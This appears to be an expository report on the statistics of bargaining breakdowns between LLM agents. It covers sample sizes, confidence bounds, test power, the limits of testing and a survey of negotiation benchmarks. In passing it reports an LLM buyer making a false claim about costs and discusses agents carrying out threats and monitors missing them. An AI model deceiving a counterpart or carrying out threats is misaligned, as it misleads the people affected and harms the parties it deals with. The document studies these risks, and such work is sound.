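# Estimating how rarely AI agents fail to reach agreement: sample sizes, rare-event methods and the limits of testing

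## What a bargaining breakdown is and what its rate measures

AI agents are programs, now mostly running on large language models (LLMs), that pursue a goal for a person or organisation over many steps. Agents with different owners often have to bargain, whether over a price, a share of computing power or who goes first where two lanes of traffic merge. Most of these encounters end in agreement. A few end in deadlock, and a very few might end in sabotage or in one side carrying out a threat. Estimating how often these failures happen is a problem in rare-event statistics, and the first step is to decide which outcomes to count.

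A seller will accept 60 or more for a machine, and a buyer will pay up to 80, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller opens at 95 and the buyer at 50. When time runs out, the seller is asking 78 and the buyer is offering 66, so there is no sale. Economists call the two limits reservation values, and the span between them, here 60 to 80, the range of possible agreement. Any price inside this range is better for both parties than no sale; at 70, each gains 10. The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if talks fail, which here is zero. By failing to agree, the two miss out on a combined gain of 20. Either could have prevented this by accepting the other's last offer. The buyer would have gained 2 at a price of 78, and the seller 6 at a price of 66.

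A bargaining breakdown is an encounter that ends in deadlock, forced settlement or escalation although some available outcome was better for every party. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), similarly defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict more broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing) in a setting where interests partly clash.

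A broader definition of breakdown also includes poor agreements. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of LLM agents divide shared resources between private projects. A single agent could find the best joint division, but pairs consistently missed it, in part because they fell back on equal splits. Those splits were worse than the best division, but they were still agreements. Such agreements are common enough to obscure the rate of actual failures to agree if both are counted together.

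### Correct refusals and the scoring rule

If the limits are swapped, so that the seller needs at least 80 and the buyer can pay at most 60, no price suits both, and walking away is a correct refusal. Someone who doesn't know these private limits can't tell it from a breakdown, because in both cases the parties talk and don't make a sale.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, made this separation part of their price-negotiation test, TERMS-Bench. The evaluator knows both limits and computes

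Δ = buyer's limit − seller's limit.

Where Δ is positive, a deal is possible, and a high share of runs (complete plays of a bargaining scenario) should end in agreement. Where Δ is negative, none should, because any agreement means that somebody accepted a loss. Pooling the two kinds of scenario would be badly misleading, because if a third of them allow no deal, an agent that never errs still fails to agree a third of the time. The hard cases are those with Δ near zero, where the agent can't easily tell a small gap between the limits from a narrow range of possible agreement.

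*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 330 of 1,080 bargaining trials, about 31%, ended without agreement, and it labels all 330 as breakdowns. Under the definition above, a trial is a breakdown only if some settlement would have left both drivers better off, so the breakdown rate may be lower than 31%.

Some runs are hard to classify even when the limits are known. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of the model Claude Sonnet 5. Each knew its own limit and knew that a mutually profitable price existed. One copy accepted an offer that would have lost it money, although it had recommended rejection in its own explanation. A safeguard blocked the trade, and both received zero. A mechanical check of whether a deal was possible and whether one happened marks this as a breakdown, but a judge model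 reading the transcript for signs of dispute might find none. The scoring rule, which decides whether a run counts as a breakdown, has to settle such cases before anyone computes a rate.

### Deadlock and escalation

Deadlock cost the buyer and seller a combined 20. Suppose instead that the seller sues, claiming that the buyer had promised to purchase, and each spends 15 on lawyers. If the court dismisses the case, each loses 15, which leaves them jointly 50 worse off than if they had made a deal. If the court forces a settlement by ordering a sale at 70, each gains 10 from the trade but loses 5 overall after legal fees. Both would have preferred to agree on the same price without the lawsuit.

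*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a general account of how talks end between AI agents that can make credible commitments. They end either when the two sides' demands are compatible or when the sides commit to incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. If the demands are incompatible, each side follows the policy it already had for that case, which might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. A test that records only "no deal" cannot distinguish a harmless stalemate from a fight, so the data need a separate entry for severity.

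Delay is a milder loss than a breakdown. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, scores efficiency both with and without a penalty for the number of rounds used. A deal reached in the last round does not count as a breakdown, though the delay may have greatly reduced its value.

### Why capable parties still fail

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would prefer a settlement. He showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons rational states might fail to reach them. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

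Private information can do its damage without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose the seller, whose limit is 60, may name one price, take it or leave it, and thinks the buyer's limit equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 110. A price p brings a gain of p − 60 and finds a buyer with probability (110 − p)/50. The expected gain,

(p − 60)(110 − p)/50,

is highest at p = 85. There it comes to 12.5, against 8 for the cautious price of 70. So the seller asks 85, and the buyer with a limit of 80 refuses. If the seller's beliefs are accurate, half of all such encounters break down, and every one of those buyers would have paid more than 60. Talking does not easily help, because every buyer has a reason to plead poverty. LLM agents do this sort of thing too: *Who Should Know What?* includes a false claim about costs in a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller.

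The harm private information does depends on the rules of the exchange. In the bargaining model behind *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, theory predicts that rational parties agree within two rounds whenever there is anything to gain, even when they have private information. That does not hold in general. Hammond and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that nobody can guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who each privately know what the good is worth to them.

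Bargaining can also fail when the two sides make incompatible commitments. The seller might commit never to go below 75 and the buyer never to go above 65, each hoping that the other will give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that such commitments need not be cynical, since an agent may refuse offers it considers unfair so that others cannot exploit it. Two such agents can still clash if they have different ideas of fairness, with one favouring the largest total and the other the most equal division.

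Bargaining can also break down because nobody can enforce the promises. If the seller can take the 70 and ship nothing, a sensible buyer won't pay in advance, and a sale that both want does not happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* acknowledges that agents would avoid some of these failures if they could prove their private limits and bind themselves to their promises. It also warns that strategic pressure early in a contest between several advanced systems could make these cooperative tools risky to adopt. The ability to commit also has a drawback, since it makes threats credible as well.

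*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining breakdowns need not fade as agents get smarter, because choosing a common standard of fairness favours one side or the other and so is itself a bargaining problem, which extra skill does not remove. The article allows that advanced agents might reason their way to a standard both can accept, but says there is no guarantee that training will select for such agents. Hammond and colleagues likewise trace bargaining failure to strategic incentives, which general progress in AI may leave in place. Some observed failures have less fundamental causes. Yao and colleagues also found agents that lost track of the shared history or clung to their opening proposals, and better models seem much more likely to fix those faults.

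### Who wants breakdown measured

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that works to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. Its main worry is suffering that one system deliberately inflicts in a conflict with another. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out the organisation's programme for measuring what makes AI systems prone to such conflict, including spite, vengefulness, a tendency to make large threats, and a lack of skills for finding mutually beneficial solutions. Taylor wants measurements that predict behaviour when the stakes are highest, but acknowledges that researchers cannot now simulate those situations faithfully enough to check the predictions, and may never be able to. As a fallback, Taylor proposes looking for measurements that predict well across the settings researchers can check.

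Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, but the systems then interact with one another in use. Evaluations with several agents could inform decisions about which systems to restrict or watch more closely. But rival developers would have to test their products together, and commercial secrecy makes that difficult.

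### A rate for a whole arrangement

That last obstacle matters because a breakdown rate is never the property of one model. In full it is

b = P(breakdown | agents, counterparts, scenarios, protocol, scoring rule),

and a change in any item on the right can change b. In the driving study above, agreement rates varied with the objectives the agents had, and were lower when traffic was equally dense on both sides than when it was not.

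Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment that illustrates how an agent's failure rate depends on its counterpart. Two GPT-3.5 models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, the pair failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%). After the researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Both models had the same goal, so strictly this was a failure of coordination, not bargaining. But testing either model alone could not have revealed the 77.5% failure rate, because each followed a good rule and the failures came from combining them.

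Something similar should hold in bargaining itself. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that a system usually does well against counterparts like those it met in training, so the main worry is systems that were developed independently. It compares this with people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or vetoes. Average offers from Western students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the sum, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. There is some evidence that such differences make pairs from different societies cooperate less, but the paper calls it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

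TERMS-Bench tests every agent against the same simulated counterparts, so differences in score come from the agents being tested. The breakdown rate is still specific to that simulator.

### Two sources of chance

Suppose a tester draws a scenario s at random from a stated pool and plays it once. Chance enters through the draw, and enters again through the play, because LLMs choose their words partly at random and the same scenario can go well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Let b(s) be the probability of breakdown in scenario s, and let X be 1 if the run breaks down and 0 if it does not. The breakdown rate for the pool is the average of b(s), and the variance of X splits in two:

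Var(X) = Var[b(s)] + E[b(s)(1 − b(s))].

Var[b(s)] is the variance due to which scenario came up, and the remaining term is the variance due to how the agents happened to play it. Wang (2025) applies the same law to ordinary test questions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise.

How the variance splits between and within scenarios can matter more than its total. Suppose every scenario in one pool breaks down 1% of the time, while in another pool 99 scenarios out of 100 never break down and the last one always does. Both pools have a breakdown rate of 1% and the same total variance. A tester who picks one scenario at random and plays it 1,000 times will see about ten breakdowns in the first pool, but has a 99% chance of seeing none in the second.

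Real tests differ in this way. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of LLMs averaged roughly 83%. The models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, on word problems about tables than on questions about logical fallacies. Wang finds that when models are compared on common benchmarks, prediction noise is typically the larger part, and repeated attempts average it away. It is doubtful that this carries over to breakdowns, because a rare failure may well occur only in a handful of peculiar scenarios, which replaying the ordinary ones will never reach.

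Which variance matters depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider set of similar questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. For a bargaining agent, the population of interest is the deals it will face, and someone has to describe that population before a rate over it is meaningful.

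### Limits, objectives and tests

People who want breakdowns to be rare can express the wish in different ways. A hard constraint is a requirement that the system must meet whatever else it achieves. With m as the highest acceptable breakdown rate, it reads

b ≤ m,

and m = 0 is the strictest version. A tail-risk threshold is the numerical limit that a hard constraint places on a rare, severe outcome. If L is the loss in a run and ℓ the loss that counts as severe, the threshold is the number τ in

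P(L ≥ ℓ) ≤ τ.

With ℓ set at 50, the buyer and seller's dismissed lawsuit falls under the limit and their simple deadlock does not. A weighted objective, by contrast, subtracts the expected cost of breakdowns from the value of agreements. With V for the average value of agreements per run and c for the cost of one breakdown, the score is

J = V − c·b.

A weighted objective and a hard constraint can rank the same systems differently. Suppose one agent earns 12 per run and breaks down once in 1,000 runs, while a more careful agent earns 11.5 and breaks down once in 100,000. If each breakdown costs 100, the first agent scores higher on the weighted objective, by 11.9 to about 11.5. The careful agent scores higher only when a breakdown costs more than about 505. A hard limit of one breakdown in 10,000 runs excludes the first agent however much a breakdown costs.

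To check a limit, a tester treats each run as a yes-or-no trial and counts the breakdowns. A clean record, meaning a set of runs with no breakdowns, does not show that the rate is zero. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the true rate is twice that, 100 independent runs will still have no breakdowns about 82% of the time. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound, which is the highest breakdown rate that the observed runs do not rule out at a stated confidence, conventionally 95%.

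False certification means passing a system whose true breakdown rate exceeds the limit. Power is the probability that the test passes a system that meets the limit, and a tester who considers only false certification can easily design a test with very little power. Suppose the limit is one in 100 and the tester demands 500 independent runs without a breakdown. A system with a true rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, will fail that test about four times in ten.

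## How many clean runs a safety threshold requires

For a limit of one in 100, a test of 500 clean runs is longer than it needs to be. To find the shortest test that will do, suppose the true breakdown rate sits exactly at the limit m. Each run then ends without a breakdown with probability 1 − m, and n independent runs all do so with probability (1 − m)^n. A worse system has a smaller chance still. So if n is large enough that

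(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05,

a system over the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record, and false certification stays at or below 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small.

| Limit on the breakdown rate | Clean runs needed | Time at one minute per run, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
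| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

Making the limit on the failure rate ten times stricter requires ten times as many runs. Testers can run negotiations in parallel, so time is less of a constraint than money and the supply of realistic scenarios.

The same algebra, solved for the failure rate, gives an upper confidence bound of about 3/n after n clean runs. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. A researcher who watches 40 negotiations all end in agreement can rule out only breakdown rates above about 7%.

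The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular system is within the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test began and how many systems the developer has tried. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### When a breakdown turns up

The rule of three covers only clean records. For a test with k breakdowns in n runs, the usual choice is the exact bound named after Clopper and Pearson. It is the rate u at which k or fewer breakdowns would have a probability of just 5%:

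Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · u^j · (1 − u)^(n − j) = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs break down. With k = 0 the sum has one term, and u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule again.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this bound for control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. The paper rejects the more familiar interval based on the bell curve because it is unreliable near zero. With no failures that interval has no width, so five clean runs would seem to prove a failure rate of zero. For a limit of 5% and a confidence of 90%, the paper's test requires 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. With 100 failures it requires 2,275 episodes, so the observed rate must be no higher than about 4.4%. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot failed in 4.64% of 10,000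 episodes, and the test still rejected it because the upper bound was 5.14%, above the 5% limit.

To show with 95% confidence that a system breaks down in at most one run in 1,000, testers need 2,995 runs with no breakdown, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. The bound is exact only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose testers plan 2,995 runs and add another 1,747 if one breakdown appears. GS and colleagues recommend something close to this, adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. A system with a true breakdown rate of one in 1,000 would pass the first stage 5% of the time and get a second chance whenever it had exactly one breakdown, which brings its total chance of passing to about 7.6%. Testers who want the option to extend need to include it in the error calculation before they start.

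Testing several conditions at once also requires more runs. GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine combinations of noise and adjusted every bound to allow for nine chances of error. If a bargaining test has nine types of scenario and the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence overall, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for every type, the same correction requires about 5,190 clean runs per type, or about 46,700 in total. Pooling the types would require fewer runs, but the pooled bound would cover only the average failure rate, which can hide large differences between types. One of the controllers failed in 0.8% of episodes with no noise and in 92% once the researchers added a little noise to its observations.

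### Good systems that fail the test

Even the shortest test often fails systems that meet the limit. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs and a test of 2,995 runs, a system whose true failure rate is half the limit passes with probability 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%. A system at a tenth of the limit passes about 74% of the time, and one at a hundredth of the limit passes 97% of the time.

The remedy is a longer test that tolerates a few breakdowns. Every row below keeps false certification at 5% for the same limit.

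| Runs | Breakdowns allowed | Power at half the limit | Power at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 6,294 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 10,511 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |
| 16,959 | 10 | 77% | over 99% |

Extra runs help because larger counts vary less relative to their size. In 2,995 runs, a system at the limit averages three breakdowns and one at half the limit averages 1.5, which are hard to tell apart. In 16,959 runs, the averages are 17 and 8.5, which are easier to distinguish. Giving a system at half the limit an 80% chance of passing takes about 19,400 runs, more than six times the minimum. But if the developer expects a breakdown rate one-tenth of the limit, doubling the minimum is enough.

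Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine the same trade-off from the opposite side. They fix the chance of rejecting a good system at 5% and calculate the chance of accepting a system with ten times the failure rate. That chance is more than half if the test ends at the first failure, and about 2% if it continues until the third.

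For any limit m above zero, a system that meets the limit will still break down occasionally, and a long enough test will record some of those breakdowns. A rule that permits two breakdowns is therefore reasonable, although a regulator might not want to sign it when the breakdowns are sabotage or threats carried out. That objection has some force in the strictest case, m = 0, where one genuine breakdown shows that the system fails to meet the limit.

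### How much a clean record should change an opinion

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the sets of prompts that developers use to check AI models for harmful output. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59% chance of a clean record on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed at that rate. At a rate of one in 100, seven of the eight are large enough. The same formula applies to negotiation runs, so 520 clean negotiations leave open any failure rate up to about one in 174.

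Kaur also asks how far a clean record should shift someone's belief. The comparison is between two hypotheses: that the rate is p, which is too high, and that it is half that, which is acceptable. Halving is the improvement that Kaur says safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

gives the factor by which n clean runs multiply the odds of the higher rate. With 520 runs and p at one in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

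The 2,995-run test provides stronger evidence, but perhaps not as strong as "95% confidence" suggests. Its Λ is 0.22, which lowers a 50% probability that the system is bad to 18%. Λ is the 5% chance that the bad system passes divided by the 22% chance that the acceptable one does, so the low power of the zero-failure test also weakens the evidence from a pass. If the acceptable system's failure rate is a tenth of the limit, Λ falls to about 0.07 and the same record is much stronger evidence. Many of the results therefore depend on Kaur's choice to set that rate at half the limit, and a reader who expects good systems to be far below the limit can take more reassurance from a pass.

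The required Λ depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the system is considered equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's decision rule requires a Λ of 0.01. That takes 915 clean runs when the failure rate in question is one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

For any fixed budget there is a rate below which even a perfect record barely matters. With at most N runs, clean results can reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value only if p exceeds roughly

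−ln τ / (N/2).

Kaur assumes a budget that allows N = 100,000 runs and requires only that clean runs halve the odds. The boundary is then about 1.4 in 100,000, or one in 72,000. Below it, no affordable set of clean runs would halve the odds. Ten times the budget would lower the boundary tenfold.

Kaur notes that a more sensitive scoring rule can move a category of harm over this boundary, because it counts more events and so raises p. This helps if the old rule missed actual breakdowns, but is less useful if the new rule only adds milder events. For example, a tester who counts threats made instead of threats carried out may find a rate high enough to measure, but this gives no tighter limit on how often threats are carried out.

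Kaur also works out when one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean record. For the same two hypotheses, the two observations carry equal weight at about

p = ln 2 / n,

which is one in 750 for 520 runs and one in 144,000 for 100,000 runs. In a 2,995-run negotiation test it would be about one in 4,300. Below the crossing rate the failure counts for more. At one in 100,000 and 520 runs, it carries some 266 times as much evidence as the clean record, measured in bits, and yet it can only double the odds of the higher rate. The imbalance arises because the clean record is worth almost nothing.

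Above the crossing rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure, and Kaur emphasizes this against critics who think safety benchmarks are worthless. At a rate of one in 100, the clean record is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single failure in 520 runs. But at that rate both results suggest safety, because the bad system would average five failures and the acceptable one between two and three. A single failure suggests danger only below twice the crossing rate.

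These results hold only if the runs are approximately independent and share one breakdown rate under a fixed scoring rule. Tests that replay a few scenario templates do not meet these conditions, so their clean records are weaker evidence of a low breakdown rate than the same number of clean independent runs would be.

### From one negotiation to thousands

A deployed agent may negotiate thousands of times. If each negotiation breaks down independently with probability b, the chance of at least one breakdown in N negotiations is

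1 − (1 − b)^N.

Butler and Finelli use this formula to convert a failure rate per input into a failure rate per flight. A system that completed 2,995 clean runs could still have a breakdown rate b as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 10% over 100 negotiations, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.9% over 10,000. An agent that passed the test could therefore still be almost certain to break down at least once in a busy first year.

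If an operator wants at most a 5% chance of any breakdown in N negotiations, the breakdown rate per negotiation, b, can be no higher than about 0.051/N. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 58.4 × N clean runs, or about 584,000 runs for 10,000 negotiations.

This figure is too pessimistic for some purposes, because it puts a 5% allowance for error in the test on top of a 5% chance of breakdown in use. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% upper bounds may backfire when used in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when analysts combine several such bounds. Suppose 3,000 runs show no breakdown of any kind, and an analyst bounds each of ten kinds of breakdown at one in 1,000. The ten bounds add up to one in 100, although the same runs bound the total directly at one in 1,000.

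A direct forecast avoids the stacking. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Counting runs instead of hours, a 95% chance of getting through N negotiations without a breakdown requires 19N clean runs, or 190,000 for 10,000 negotiations. That is a third of the earlier figure. If there are only as many clean runs as planned negotiations, the chance of avoiding a breakdown is one half.

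Scale also explains why some industries set limits that seem extreme. Critical systems in airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this leaves about a one in ten chance that a given system will cause at least one catastrophic failure. For an AI agent with millions of users, a limit of one failure per million negotiations would be less demanding than the airliner requirement.

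### Claims beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A test with reasonable error rates needs three failures, which would take 342 years even with the 10,000 copies.

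They argue that, for systems that run continuously in real time, statistical testing cannot establish a failure rate below about one in 10 million hours. They don't say that systems this reliable are impossible to build, and they accept that tests can measure higher, more ordinary failure rates.

Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that matters for bargaining agents. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't speed it up much. If a system received only one input a day and each took a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time before the first failure under the same requirement would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. An agent that negotiates a few times a day is much closer to this slow system than to a flight computer. Its owner can also run thousands of copies, whereas they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. Testing time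 is therefore a weaker obstacle for these agents, but each run still costs money, and a simulated counterpart may not behave like a real one.

Adding a separate monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to what makes the agent fail. Suppose a negotiating agent tries to carry out a threat once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is one in a million, which can be estimated from two tests of about 3,000 trials each. If the same confusing scenarios cause both to fail, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli show that testing for this saves no time, because the rate at which both fail together must itself be below the target, and checking that takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson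 in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement is not a shortcut either, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six repairs. By extrapolation, the program would reach the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system, where total testing had to increase nearly twelvefold to raise the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units.

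Fixing a program after a failure can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make it. The tester can be confident in the repaired version only after watching it run for a long time without failure. The same ought to apply to retraining an AI agent after a breakdown, because the earlier clean runs came from a different system. It may apply more strongly, since training can alter behaviour in scenarios unrelated to the one that failed.

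Littlewood and Strigini also consider whether other evidence could fill the gap. A good development process provides only limited assurance. If a method has produced ten successes in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product will also succeed is 11 in 12. Mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining a good track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their judgement not dramatically more. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but only if the belief were justified. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must already believe that figure before testing begins.

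Some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people learned this from extensive use. Littlewood and Strigini think nobody can use the methods they survey to show a failure rate that low before a system goes into use.

One response they discuss is to avoid relying on such a claim. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow a safety analysis to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. Plants that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protective mechanisms. For a bargaining agent, it would take about 30,000 clean runs to support the equivalent figure, and the owner would have to limit the damage from the remaining breakdowns with, for example, a cap on what the agent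 can commit or a rule that a person must approve any threat.

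## What negotiation and social-dilemma tests can rule out

In February 2025 researchers at MIT held an online competition in which AI agents completed more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. That is six times the 30,000 runs without a breakdown needed to support a limit of one breakdown in 10,000. But any two agents met only twice in each scenario, and two runs give very little information about how often that pair fails. Smaller tests of bargaining agents also have too few runs of any one arrangement.

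### Six tests and their sizes

NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform, tested four models. Its successors cover more models and far more runs. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on bargaining exercises from business-school courses. In one part, two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer. In another, different models negotiate with each other in three further scenarios. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over real products, including cars and houses, for up to 30 rounds.

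For the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) asked 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. They then had the agents negotiate with one another over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job contract.

In the driving study, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, one agent bargains for the self-driving cars on a road and another for the human drivers. Each claims a share of the road space. This is close to a social dilemma, where each party can gain by taking more but everyone loses if they all do. If the two claims fit on the road, both sides get what they claimed; otherwise, they keep bargaining for up to five rounds.

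The table also includes TERMS-Bench, in which 13 LLM agents bargain with a simulated counterpart, and the supply-chain study, in which nine models negotiate contracts. The last two columns use the zero-failure rule to show what breakdown rate a single condition and the whole test would each rule out if no breakdowns had occurred, although most of these tests did record some.

| Test | Runs per condition | Total runs | Breakdowns observed | Ruled out by one clean condition | Ruled out by a clean total |
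|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, TERMS-Bench | 25 per counterpart type, kind of scenario, role and opener | 1,800 per agent, 1,200 with a possible deal | From 1 to about 574 per agent | above 11% | above 0.25% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, main block | 15 per model and setting | 2,160 | 24 | above 18% | above 0.14% |
| Driving study | 3 per traffic state, pair of objectives and knowledge setting | 1,080 | 330 | above 63% | above 0.28% |
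| Zhu and colleagues, *The Automated but Risky Game* | 50 per pairing and budget | 20,250 | Deadlocks, most common among weak buyers with low budgets | above 5.8% | above 0.015% |
| Zhu and colleagues, *PieArena*, same model on both sides | 20 per model | 260 | 20 runs without a verified deal | above 14% | above 1.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, *PieArena*, different models | 6 per ordered pairing and scenario | 2,808 | 3.5% to 21% of runs, depending on the model | above 39% | above 0.11% |
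| Vaccaro and colleagues | 2 per pairing and scenario | 180,098 | Impasses, more often with domineering agents | above 78% | above 0.0017% |

In TERMS-Bench, a third of each agent's runs allow no deal, so only 1,200 of the 1,800 can break down. The consumer-market total comes from 81 pairings of buyer and seller models, each with 50 products and five budgets. The PieArena rows cover the models without extra scaffolding, while the project as a whole collected more than 25,000 transcripts.

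### From total runs to runs per condition

The MIT competition ran 180,098 negotiations, but only a small share involved any particular agent or pair. If none of the negotiations had broken down, that would rule out an overall breakdown rate above about one in 60,000. Each negotiation involved two agents, so each of the 451 agents took part in about 800 on average, and 800 runs without a breakdown would rule out only rates above one in 270. Two particular agents met only twice in each scenario, and a pair that breaks down half the time would still reach agreement in both runs a quarter of the time.

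The relevant count depends on who is using the results. A regulator who wants to know how often agents written by a broad crowd of people fail can use the total, with some allowance for each agent appearing hundreds of times. A company choosing one agent has about 800 runs of that agent to use. Two firms whose agents will meet every day have only two runs between those agents.

The supply-chain study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, includes 9,840 negotiations in ten blocks. In the main block, each of nine models plays against itself 15 times in each of 16 settings, for 240 runs per model. If no runs failed, the results would rule out failure rates above 0.14% for the whole block, 1.2% for one model and 18% for one model in one setting. One extension, which removed the cost of delay from the agents' instructions, has 540 negotiations. With no failures, these would rule out rates above 0.55%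 overall. An even split among the nine models would give each 60 runs, enough to rule out rates above 4.9% for that model.

Tests also differ in whether they repeat scenarios. Zhang and colleagues have each agent play 1,800 different scenarios once each, with the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words) at zero. This design can miss a failure that depends on an unlucky choice of words. The supply-chain study sets the temperature at 1 and replays a few settings many times, so it can miss a failure that depends on an unusual scenario.

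### Breakdown rates that the tests measured

All 330 of the driving study's trials without agreement were breakdowns, because by the study's own scoring both sides always had a better outcome available. When five rounds pass without agreement, a fallback rule divides the road in proportion to traffic. The scoring takes 10% off for each round of delay, so the fallback shares keep only about 66% of their value. Both sides would have received the full value if they had agreed on those same shares in the first round.

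The breakdown rate varied widely with the agents' instructions. With two aggressive agents, 187 of 270 trials (69%) broke down. When only the human drivers' agent had instructions to be fair, 101 of 270 did, and when only the self-driving cars' agent had them, 41 of 270 did. With two fair-minded agents, only 1 of 270 trials broke down. The rate also varied with traffic, with 51 of 120 trials breaking down where the two kinds of vehicle were equally dense.

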